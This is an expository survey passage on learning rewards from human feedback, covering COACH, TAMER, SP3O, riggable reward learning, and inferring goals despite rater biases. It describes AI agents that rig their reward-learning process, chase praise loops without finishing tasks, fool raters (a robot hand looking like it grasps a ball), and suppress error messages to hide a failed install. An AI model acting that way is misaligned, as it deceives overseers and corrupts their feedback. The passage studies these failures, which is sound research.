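MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on their proposal that a rating measures the advantage over the learner's current policy. Actor-critic programs normally have two parts: an actor that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates how much better or worse each action was than usual. In COACH the trainer takes the critic's place. After an action $a$ in state $s$ receives the rating $f$, the policy's adjustable parameters $\theta$ change by

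$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. If the ratings equal $A^\pi$ on average, these changes follow the slope of the expected total reward, and the learner needs no estimate of the reward or of any value.

Suppose a learner at the fork goes on with probability $p$ and then always opens the good door, worth 2. Its average total is $1 + p$, so going on has an advantage of $1 - p$ and stopping has an advantage of $-p$. The praise for going on falls from 0.5 when $p = 0.5$ to 0.1 when $p = 0.9$. MacGlashan and colleagues call this diminishing returns, so trainers can give less feedback as the learner improves.

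The advantage can also change sign. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 1 and 2. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 while the learner nearly always takes the worst action, but about −1 once the learner nearly always takes the best. A trainer can therefore reward the middle action while it is an improvement and criticise it later.

COACH is guaranteed only to reach a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. In the fork, a learner that usually opens the worthless door does worse by going on than by stopping, so an honest trainer praises stopping. The learner then enters the room less often, receives fewer ratings at the doors, and may end up with a reward of 1 when it could have had 2.

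The dog-training experiment is the main evidence that people rate in this way. It clearly shows that ratings depend on the learner's past behaviour, but the ratings don't match the advantage exactly. A dog that repeats its usual middling route is doing no better or worse than usual, so its step should have earned a rating near 0, but it earned −18.3. People who had watched the good dog should have given the lowest rating, but they gave −10.8, which did not differ reliably from −18.3. The raters were told to teach the shortest safe route, and may have compared each step partly with the dog's habits and partly with that goal.

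### What happens if the learner assumes a fixed standard

An older method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), treats ratings as independent of the learner's policy. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the trainer has a desired policy in mind, and a rating roughly equals the value of taking the action and then following that policy. TAMER fits a function that predicts the ratings and takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

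This works if trainers keep to one standard. If their praise tapers off, the learner can forget what it has learned. In the example with three actions, suppose the trainer rates the middle action +1 early on. The trainer rates the best action +2 at first, then +0.1 three times as the learner gets used to it. The four ratings average about 0.6, so a learner that fits the average switches back to the middle action.

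MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of forgetting on a wheeled robot. They trained it with TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, using many quick rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it a single reward for staying, which was weaker than the earlier bursts. This lowered the predicted reward for staying below that for driving, and the robot drove off. COACH avoids the problem because any praise for an action makes that action more likely.

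The robot learned all five tested behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three that the trainer could teach directly but failed to learn the two that required building on earlier lessons. However, the only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used the strategies that COACH supports. The test therefore shows what a skilled trainer can achieve with COACH, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary users.

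*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks, and people used it to teach tasks in Minecraft in 10 to 15 minutes. To get more from each rating, the program stores rated stretches of behaviour and learns from them repeatedly, which brings back the problem of outdated estimates. The program adjusts for how much more or less often its current policy would choose the stored actions than its old policy did, but it can't adjust the ratings, which compared those actions with the old policy. For example, early praise for the middle action is still stored as praise after that action has become a mistake.

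### Other ways of rating

Trainers may not rate by advantage, so Shah and colleagues asked whether one algorithm could handle several kinds of ratings. They considered immediate rewards, advantages over the current policy, and a rating of 1 when an action agrees with the policy the trainer has in mind and 0 otherwise. The table applies these to a learner that goes on half the time and always opens the good door, which is worth 2.

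| What the trainer rates | Stop | Go on | TAMER's choice at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Stop |
| Agreement with the desired policy | 0 | 1 | Go on |
| Advantage over the current policy | −0.5 | +0.5 | Go on |

TAMER fails on immediate rewards because it assumes the trainer has already taken the future into account. E-COACH, Shah and colleagues' variant of COACH, instead lets each rating affect every earlier action in the episode. With immediate rewards, the rating of 2 for opening the good door also strengthens the earlier decision to go on. With advantages, the later ratings average out to zero, so each action in effect keeps only its own rating. With marks for agreement, the total is highest when every action matches the desired policy.

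Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges in all three cases, but the guarantee is limited. For immediate rewards, the proof does not rule out stopping at a local optimum or at a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the policy is not the best nearby. For agreement marks, the proof assumes that E-COACH comes close to the best policy for collecting marks, then shows that this policy also does well at the real task.

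E-COACH also discounts later ratings, which the original COACH does not. In Shah and colleagues' example, moving right earns 10, while moving left earns 4 and then 10. Moving left is better only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.6, but when each rating equals the immediate reward, the original COACH moves left for any $\gamma$.

In a simulated ten-by-ten grid, E-COACH did well with all three kinds of ratings, while TAMER struggled with immediate rewards and advantages. Q-learning, a standard method that treats ratings as rewards, also did well with all three, though nobody has proved that it should with advantages. Advantage ratings change when the policy changes, and the new ratings change the policy again, so the two have to converge together.

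These proofs also assume that trainers stick to one way of rating. Zhang and colleagues report that some real trainers mostly reward correct actions and ignore wrong ones, others mostly punish, and some hardly respond. In one study, changing the instructions changed what a trainer's silence meant. A learner would need to find out which kind of trainer it has, and might have to keep checking.

### Forecasting the policy on the screen

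Comparisons can depend on the learner too. The August 2026 method *SP3O* assumes that raters add up the rewards in a segment and then forecast how well the policy they are watching will do afterwards. A segment with $L$ steps has the score

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\big[Q^{\pi}(s_L,a_L) + \xi\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy on the screen and $\xi$ is the rater's forecasting error, which can be anything up to a limit $\nu$. Someone who watches a learner go on at the fork, and knows that it always opens the worthless door, gives that choice a score of 0 and stopping a score of 1.

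Comparisons go out of date when the policy changes, so the method collects new ones in each round. It records the current policy, cuts the recordings into segments, asks raters to compare them, and converts the share of raters who prefer one segment into a difference in scores. It then uses these differences to improve the policy. The paper proves that the comparisons give the right direction for improving the policy when it is the same policy that was recorded. After the first update within a round, the two differ slightly, so the method limits how far the policy can move before it collects new comparisons.

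Longer segments leave less forecasting error in the score, but raters can watch fewer of them in the same time. The error bound has two parts, one proportional to $\sqrt{L/N}$, where $L$ is the segment length and $N$ is the total number of steps that raters watch, and the other equal to $\gamma^{L-1}\nu$, where $\nu$ is the largest forecasting error. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same viewing time, increasing the length from 5 to 50 steps reduces the second part from 96% to 61% of $\nu$ but makes the first part about three times as large. In a simulated running task, the best length increased with the viewing budget, as expected from the bound.

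*SP3O* did better than three rival methods on long tasks with simulated robots. The raters were also simulated. They knew the true rewards, and their forecast was what actually happened in the rest of the recording, so the result doesn't show that people can forecast as the model requires. A second test trained a language model to be less toxic, but a program scored each sentence without looking ahead.

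The method also needs a lot of feedback. The robot experiments used 50 simulated answers for every pair of segments. For a task with 1,000 steps and segments of 50 steps, that is 45,000 answers per round, or 4.5 million over the 100 rounds of training. The paper acknowledges that the method suits only settings where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggests using AI feedback or a trained preference model instead.

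### When a learner can choose what it will learn

A learner like COACH changes the feedback it receives, but only as a side effect of improving. A more capable agent might predict how its actions will affect the reward function it ends up with, and plan accordingly. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse an agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it. They assume that the agent maximises its expected score under whichever reward function it finally learns.

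In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives 1, because banking is the easier career to succeed in.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world settle what the reward function should be and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. Formally, if $h$ is the full history of what the agent did and saw, and $\mu$ stands for a possible world, there must be fixed probabilities $P(R \mid \mu)$ such that

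$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

A weaker property is that the process is *unriggable*, meaning that the agent's choice of policy doesn't change the expected reward function. Otherwise the process is *riggable*. Whether the child's process is riggable depends on what the child knows about the parents.

| What the child knows about the parents | Uninfluenceable | Unriggable |
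|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Each gives either answer with equal probability, independently | No | Yes |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | No | No |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals the answer. If they answer independently, the child has an even chance of either career whichever parent it asks, so it can't favour banking by choosing whom to ask. But in a world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the result depends on whom the child asks, so the facts about that world don't determine it.

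Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program whose side and reward function depend on a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the program plays white and is rewarded if white wins. If it lands tails, the program plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the flip, the program can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the program does best by making the swap, because it then has to lose, which is much easier than winning.

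In a riggable process, the agent may accept a guaranteed loss to get the reward function it can satisfy most easily. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and that asking the mother reduces its reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Asking her was a mistake when judged by either reward function alone. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, and that every riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

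They then trained agents in a small grid. Money lay one step north of the start, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct. An agent that asked nobody gave each career half the weight.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Score it expects | Score by the mother's answer |
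|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Independent, even odds | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| Always the same, even odds | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but the learning process counts her answer only once the agent has heard it, so the agent makes a pointless trip. In the second, the agent knows that both parents would say doctor, but it avoids asking because the money is worth 5 to it until it asks.

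Armstrong and colleagues propose a general repair. The designer picks a default policy and defines the correct reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following that policy. Nothing the agent actually does can change which reward function is correct. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise whatever people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent can still write its own message, but that gives it no information about what people would have written. In the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother. The repaired agent scored 9.9, 0.9, 5.0 and 5.2 in the four cases, at least matching the ordinary agent's score in each. The comparison somewhat favours the repaired agent, because the same default also made the mother's answer the correct one.

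Ratings can depend on the learner's behaviour without making the process riggable. A learner that models the dog trainers' ratings as comparisons with its past behaviour can explain both praise and criticism with one reward function, and gains nothing by behaving badly first. But a learner that treats the ratings as the reward, and can plan across the whole session, would benefit from behaving badly at first. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which learners of this second type fell into loops that kept earning praise without finishing the task.

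The repair is also hard to implement. Designers must define what counts as asking and who counts as a parent, and the agent must be able to work out what would have happened under a policy it didn't follow. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Letting designers correct a learner's mistakes as it learns therefore gives the learner a reason to influence the corrections.

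## Can a person's goals be separated from their beliefs about the world?

Suppose the passage from the fork to the room works only 40% of the time, and the episode ends with no reward when it fails. The people who come to the fork are all newcomers with the same tastes who think the passage always works. As before, stopping is worth 1, $\beta = 1$, and 73 people out of 100 go on, so going on must be worth 2 to them. Since they expect to reach the room and open the better door, that door is worth $x = 2$.

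A learner that knows about the passage, and assumes that the newcomers know too, gets a different answer. It values going on at $0.4x$, solves $0.4x = 2$ and infers $x = 5$. It therefore values going on at 2 and also goes on. Going on is actually worth $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$, so stopping was better. The learner has copied the newcomers' mistake even though it knew the fact they were missing. The inflated estimate could also mislead it at other forks, even where the passage is reliable.

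More choices at the same fork can't correct the estimate. If people think the passage works with probability $p$, going on is worth $px$ to them, and every combination of $p$ and $x$ with $px = 2$ fits the data equally well. The learner needs either another kind of feedback or more assumptions about the people.

### Comparisons that show the outcome

Marklund and Van Roy argue that comparisons of segments can provide the missing information. Their bootstrapped return scores a segment by

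$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_n),$$

where $V(s_n)$ is the rater's own guess about what will follow the final state. The guess doesn't have to be accurate, and the rater doesn't have to know the best policy.

In the fork example, a learner could ask people to compare a segment in which someone opens the good door with one in which someone stops. Nothing follows either segment, so the log-odds of preferring the door are $x - 1$. If 73% of people prefer it, then $x = 2$. People can make this comparison without predicting whether the passage will work, so their beliefs about it don't affect the estimate. Those beliefs do affect how they judge a segment that ends at the fork, because they value the fork at 2 when it is really worth 1. But the learner can estimate the value they give the fork separately and discard it. It then plans with $x = 2$ and its own knowledge of the passage, and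 chooses to stop.

The treasure grid example works the same way. Each step has a reward of −1, so the segment with one step to the left has a partial return of −1, and the segment with two steps towards the treasure has a partial return of −2. A rater who judged by partial return would prefer the step to the left whatever they believed. Under the bootstrapped return, the preference also depends on $V$, which is high at the left edge for someone who thinks the grid wraps around.

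The learner can distinguish this expectation from a reward because a reward affects a segment's score every time the segment passes through a state, while an expectation affects it only where the segment ends. If the left edge were rewarding in itself, raters would also favour segments that passed through it and ended elsewhere.

### Why the reward can be recovered

Marklund and Van Roy turn this idea into a theorem with two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the rater's preferences between endless futures. The rater prefers the future with the higher average reward per step or, if the averages are equal, the one that gains more reward along the way.

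The second axiom connects these preferences to the segments. The rater imagines a future that follows some policy and some rules of the environment, either of which may be wrong. They prefer one segment to another exactly when they would prefer an endless future that begins with the first segment and continues as they imagine to one that begins with the second and continues as they imagine. The imagined future must also settle into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts, with each state taking up a fixed share of the time.

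The Alignment Theorem then shows that some pair of functions $r$ and $V$ reproduces the rater's preferences between segments, and that in every such pair, $r$ expresses the rater's preferences between endless futures. These include futures under the real rules of the environment, even if the rater has misunderstood those rules.

The total reward over an endless future is usually infinite, so the proof subtracts the average reward $\bar r$ of the imagined future from every reward. The remaining sum is finite and splits into the rewards inside the segment, each reduced by $\bar r$, and a value for the final state. This gives one suitable pair.

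All suitable pairs have the same reward function, apart from a positive scale and a constant added to every step. Among segments that end in the same state, $V$ cancels, so only the rewards matter. Suppose that two candidate reward functions both give the best step 1 and the worst step 0, but one gives some other step 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4. We can compare a segment that repeats this other step many times with an equally long segment made up of half best and half worst steps. The repeated step gives a higher total reward under the first function and a lower one under the second, so the two functions can't both match the rater.

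Neither difference changes a comparison between endless futures. The rater's beliefs affect only the constant subtracted from every reward. Suppose a five-by-five grid has a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. A rater who imagines the robot reaching the goal and staying there subtracts 1, which leaves 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. A rater who imagines it wandering at random subtracts 1/25, which leaves 0.96 at the goal and −0.04 elsewhere. In both cases, the goal's reward is 1 higher than that of every other square.

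This result is stronger than the theorem about regret, which guarantees the right policy only in the environment where people made their comparisons. But it also has more requirements. The proof assumes raters can compare any sequence of states and actions, including impossible ones that jump between distant places. It also requires segments of unlimited length, unless raters' errors follow the Boltzmann formula closely enough to reveal the size of their preferences. And because the constant can change the best behaviour in tasks that end early, the learner must treat "finished" as a state that continues and learn its reward too.

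### Futures that never settle down

If the imagined future must have a single long-run pattern, a segment can affect that future only temporarily. The fork meets this requirement because every path leads to the same finished state. Chess meets it if the designer uses one state for "game over" and attaches the reward to the final move. Chess would fail it with separate permanent states for "won" and "lost", because the long-run pattern would then depend on the position.

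Permanent differences in reward cause more trouble. Suppose a robot will spend the rest of time either in a workshop, earning 2 per step, or in a storeroom, earning 1. A rater who looks ahead forever prefers any segment that ends in the workshop to any that ends in the storeroom, however low the reward within the segment, because an extra point per step eventually outweighs any finite loss. No ordinary $r$ and $V$ can match these preferences for segments of every length, because the workshop's value would have to exceed the storeroom's by more than any finite number.

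However, few people look ahead forever, and the assumption matters less for those who don't. Anyone who adds up the rewards they see and then adds a finite guess about the rest is using a bootstrapped return. The step that determines the reward function applies to them wherever the guess came from. A rater who ignores the future entirely is a special case whose guess is always zero. This rater can violate the second axiom, but Marklund and Van Roy fix this by adding an imaginary zero-reward state that everything moves to when the segment ends. The theorem is therefore weakest for outcomes that people regard as permanent and refuse to trade, such as a death.

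### What the learner has to estimate

In practice, the learner puts the bootstrapped return into the Boltzmann formula and fits $r$ and $V$ together, treating $V$ as a second unknown function instead of calculating it from $r$. It therefore doesn't have to solve a planning problem, needs no model of the environment and avoids the circular dependence between rewards and values.

Separating goals from beliefs this way takes a lot of data. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two raters who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One had correct beliefs, and the other thought that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The raters chose differently when comparing three-step segments, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to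 1, or about 300 for each of the 25 rewards and 25 values it had to find.

Multiplying a rater's values (their expectations of future reward) by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning, probably because large expectations hide small differences in reward. Choosing pairs of segments that ended in the same state removed the effect of these expectations and sped up learning.

Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when the learner is wrong about how people judge. The table shows whether unlimited data would lead the learner to a reward function that matches the person's goals. In the rows for regret, the learner knows the true rules of the environment, and "yes" applies only to that environment.

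| How people really judge | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Assuming regret can fail when the rater compares single steps by partial return. Suppose that staying in a good state earns a small negative reward, leaving it for a bad state earns 0, and each step in the bad state earns −1. The rater prefers leaving to staying. A learner that assumes regret infers that leaving is the right decision, so it moves to the bad state. Assuming partial return can fail when the rater also considers the value of the state a segment leads to. Suppose that one action earns 0 and leads to a state the rater values at 1, while another earns 0.5 and leads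 to a state they value at −1. The rater prefers the first segment, and a learner that sees this pair often enough will assign the first action the higher reward, even though it earns less.

Bootstrapped return has the best record, but it also fails if people judge by regret and have mistaken beliefs. The delivery study suggests this is a real concern, because its participants gave the starting state some weight and bootstrapped return gives it none. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a separate number for the starting state, which would cover both cases. But where every action has one certain result, this extra freedom could let the learner shift reward from one step to a neighbouring step and offset the change with the two extra terms. The learned reward may then be wrong once the environment changes, as with rewards reconstructed from a policy.

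All the raters in this experiment were programs that followed the formula. The formula also assumes that watching a segment doesn't change what people believe. A real newcomer who saw the passage fail would probably trust it less in the next comparison.

### Learning what a person thinks will happen

A demonstration shows what someone did but not whether they liked the result. To interpret it, the learner has to know what the person expected to happen. Reddy, Dragan and Levine learn those expectations from tasks where the goal is already known (*Where Do You Think You're Going?*, 2018).

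Ordinary methods for learning from demonstrations take the rules of the environment as given and look for the reward. Reddy and colleagues instead take the reward as given and look for the rules the person believes in. They keep the usual equation between rewards and action values, with the soft maximum as the value of a state, but replace the real probabilities of each next state with the ones the person believes in, written $T$. The learner adjusts each task's action values and a single $T$ shared by all tasks to make the person's actions as probable as possible. It can then use $T$ to infer the reward in a new task.

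An experimenter could put a prize known to be worth 2 behind the good door at the fork. If 73% of newcomers go on, then $2p = 2$, so $p = 1$ and they believe the passage always works. The experimenter can then infer the value of any other prize from their choices.

One known task may not be enough to infer a person's beliefs in a larger environment. If someone is trying to reach a particular square, the learner can explain everything they do by supposing they expect every action to take them straight there. Tasks with different goals rule out this explanation. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the person may confuse one action's effect with another's, but expects only effects that some action could cause. This helped when the confusion was the same everywhere, as when someone always thinks the left button moves them down, but was less reliable when the confusion varied from place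 to place.

One experiment tested reward learning with a simulated user who had mixed up the buttons for moving around a seven-by-seven grid. A standard method failed to learn the reward when it assumed the user's beliefs were correct, but recovered it accurately when given the beliefs learned from known tasks. Another method, which inferred the reward and the beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the one that used known tasks.

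Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The learner considered 100 possible settings of the game's physics and found that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers used this finding to build an assistant that worked out where a player expected each button press to take them, then chose the action that would take them there. With its help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

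This is good evidence that the learned physics was useful, but not that the players believed it. Someone who understands the game perfectly but reacts slowly may play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the true rules but plan with simpler ones to save effort. The study also tested assistance, not reward learning, and its models of continuous physics had at most seven adjustable parameters.

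A person's beliefs about their partner can matter as well as their beliefs about the environment. In *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020), a robot jointly inferred what people wanted, what they could do, and what they thought the robot could do.

### People who give in or stop planning too soon

Temptation, like false beliefs, can make people act against their goals. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) model both in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They represent temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$, where $k$ sets the person's impatience. With $k = 1$ and steps of a day, \$100 now is worth more than \$110 tomorrow, which is discounted to \$55. But \$110 in 31 days is worth more than \$100 in 30 days (\$3.44 against \$3.23). The person therefore plans to wait for the \$110,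 but takes the \$100 once it is available immediately.

In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she did not foresee the temptation, setting out for the café is evidence that she prefers it, and stopping at the doughnut shop limits how strong that preference can be. Beth, who does foresee the temptation, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

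The learner uses Bayes' rule to estimate how plausible many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random error are. In one test, it was given data on a person who visited the doughnut shops twice and the café once. It gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, while a learner that did not model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

If a noodle shop along Beth's route is closed, she may also have gone that way because she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed. The learner infers that she probably likes noodles a lot if she was confident the shop was open, but if she knew it was closed, the learner can't tell from the walk whether she likes them. As with $px = 2$ at the fork, the data constrain the belief and the preference together but not separately.

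Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested a model that assumes people search for a plan only up to a limit. They compared its guesses about which of three gems someone in a maze was looking for with those of eight human observers. The searches were often inefficient or unsuccessful. The model's guesses correlated at 0.89 with the observers', and a Boltzmann model's at 0.51. When the searcher turned back to fetch a second key, the observers and the planning model changed their guesses to another gem. The Boltzmann model often didn't, because it allows for random slips that undo earlier steps.

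The planning model also did fairly well when five real people chose the actions. Three quarters of the way through, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze, and 73% of the time in a game where players spelled one of five possible words with blocks. However, the model was given a short list of possible goals and the rules of the environment.

A bias can even help the learner if the learner knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Similarly, at the fork, the log-odds of going on are $x - 1$ for someone who trusts the passage and $0.4x - 1$ for someone who knows the truth, so a change in $x$ shifts the log-odds 2.5 times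 as much for the person who is wrong.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

These methods all assume something about how people make mistakes. Learning this from behaviour would be safer, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that it is impossible.

A person can be modeled as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and false beliefs. The learner observes only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function, because a planner can ignore its input and always output $\pi$.

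Suppose someone always goes on at the fork and opens the good door. They may want the prize and plan well. They may want nothing and act out of habit, or they may enjoy each move for its own sake. They may hate the prize and be so bad at planning that they always do the opposite of what would help them. In general, if a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ explain the behaviour, so do the reward $-R$ and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before applying $p$.

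More observations don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. Without any assumption about the planner, every policy the learner could follow does badly under some possible reward function. Its loss compared with the best policy is then at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward function.

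When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. Adding one short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, makes any such program produce the policy too. A few more lines then turn it into one of the empty explanations, such as "they want nothing and always do this". The empty explanations are therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a few extra characters, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

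The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express the basic operations briefly. They also argue, but don't prove, that the true explanation is much longer than the empty ones. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are wrong about its length, the true explanation may be among the simplest, but its opposite would be about as simple.

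*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, compares this with two physical theories that make identical predictions. No observation could change their relative probability, but it doesn't matter which one a physicist uses. With preferences it does matter, because a machine trying to help would do opposite things for someone who loved the prize and someone who hated it.

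Examining how a person reaches a decision might help separate their goals from their beliefs. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, someone could read her code to see whether she used the cards or Bob's behaviour. But they would have to trust that the variable names were accurate, and a human brain has no labelled variables.

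### Trying to learn the biases anyway

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019; a different group from the developers of E-COACH) tested how few assumptions a learner needs. It models the human planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. The learner trains the network to match people's behaviour, then works backwards through it to infer the reward.

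The researchers assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This assumption doesn't rule out a planner with its sign reversed, so they added one of two others. In one version, the learner knows the rewards in some tasks and trains its planner on those first. In the other, the researchers assumed that people are close to optimal, so the learner starts with a network that imitates an optimal planner and adjusts it.

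They simulated demonstrators in random 14-by-14 grids. Some planned optimally, and others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or were too confident or too cautious about slipping off course. Each type came in two forms, one that always took the action it thought best and one that made random errors. The table gives the reward a planner earned using the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over the six types.

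| How the learner models the demonstrator | No random errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to follow the Boltzmann model | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts near optimal and adapts | 87% | 86% |
| Network that learns planner and reward from nothing | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation, assuming near-optimal planning | 96% | 48% |

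Learning the planner was more reliable than choosing a fixed model, which did well with some demonstrators and badly with others. But the learned planners were neural networks that planned imprecisely, and when demonstrators made no random errors, an exact calculation with a slightly wrong model of them did better than any network. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from imprecise planning outweighs the benefit of learning demonstrators' biases. Their results support this only for demonstrators without random errors, because for the others the exact calculation led to about half as much reward as the learned planners.

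The network that learned everything from scratch earned almost no reward, but it predicted behaviour best. In new grids with the same rewards and different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 62% to 64% for the networks that used an extra assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would lead us to expect this result. A learner can predict people well and still be wrong about what they want, so testing its predictions would not reveal the error.

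### What the successful methods assume

Choosing between two segments is also behaviour, so the impossibility result applies to comparisons too. A rater with the reward function $-r$ who always picked the segment they liked less would give the same answers as an honest rater with $r$. Marklund and Van Roy's second axiom rules this out by requiring that people choose what they prefer. The axiom restricts how preferences determine answers but not what people believe about the future, so the theorem holds however wrong those beliefs are.

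Reddy and colleagues rely on knowing people's goals. They told people to land between the flags and assumed that people tried to. If someone had preferred to crash, the researchers would have attributed the crashes to mistaken beliefs about physics. They also assumed that mistaken beliefs caused most of the errors, and that people held the same beliefs in every task.

Evans et al. and Zhi-Xuan et al. both list in advance the mistakes a person might make. When several explanations fit the person's behaviour, as with the noodle shop, the choice between them depends on the models' prior probabilities. Their comparisons with human observers are a sensible check on those priors. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. A model that agrees with human observers has probably captured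 some of these assumptions, though the observers could all be wrong in the same way.

The two assumptions that Shah and colleagues tested have different effects at the fork. Assuming that people are close to optimal rules out that they hate the prize, but makes the learner more likely to repeat its original mistake. Going on is the right decision if $x = 5$ and the newcomers know about the passage, but the wrong one if $x = 2$ and they are mistaken, so a learner that favours explanations in which people act well will choose $x = 5$. The other assumption, that the rewards of some tasks are known, avoids this error provided that people trust the passage just as much when the learner doesn't know what is behind the door.

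## What if the rater is wrong about what the AI did?

The newcomers at the fork were wrong about how the world works, but raters can also be wrong about what the AI did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. The raters sometimes praised the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it was holding the ball. A learner that assumes the raters saw correctly will infer that they wanted the hand in front of the ball.

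### Ratings that depend on beliefs

Lang and colleagues describe this problem with a model in which the AI sees every state but the rater sees only part of it, such as the lines in a log. Let $\vec s$ be the full history of a task, $G(\vec s)$ its total reward, and $\vec o$ what the rater sees of it. The rater then thinks that each possible history has some probability $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$. These probabilities form the belief matrix $B$, which has a row for each possible view and a column for each possible history. The rater scores a view by its expected return,

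$$(BG)(\vec o) = \sum_{\vec s} B(\vec s \mid \vec o)\, G(\vec s),$$

and chooses between two views with the usual Boltzmann formula. The beliefs can be any probabilities, sensible or not.

A standard learner leaves $B$ out and treats each choice as a judgement of the full history. If the history $\vec s$ determines the rater's view $O(\vec s)$, then unlimited comparisons let the learner infer, up to a constant, how good the history looks to the rater, $G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = (BG)(O(\vec s))$. Training then finds the policy $\pi$ that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, when it should maximise the average true return, $J(\pi)$.

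The installation assistant from the first section shows the effect. After installing a graphics driver, which earns a reward of 1, it can stop or try to install a package called CUDA, with or without suppressing error messages. If the CUDA installation succeeds, the total reward is 11. If it fails, the total is −4 with the error messages visible and −5 with them suppressed. When the log mentions only the driver, the assistant may have stopped there or hidden a failed CUDA installation.

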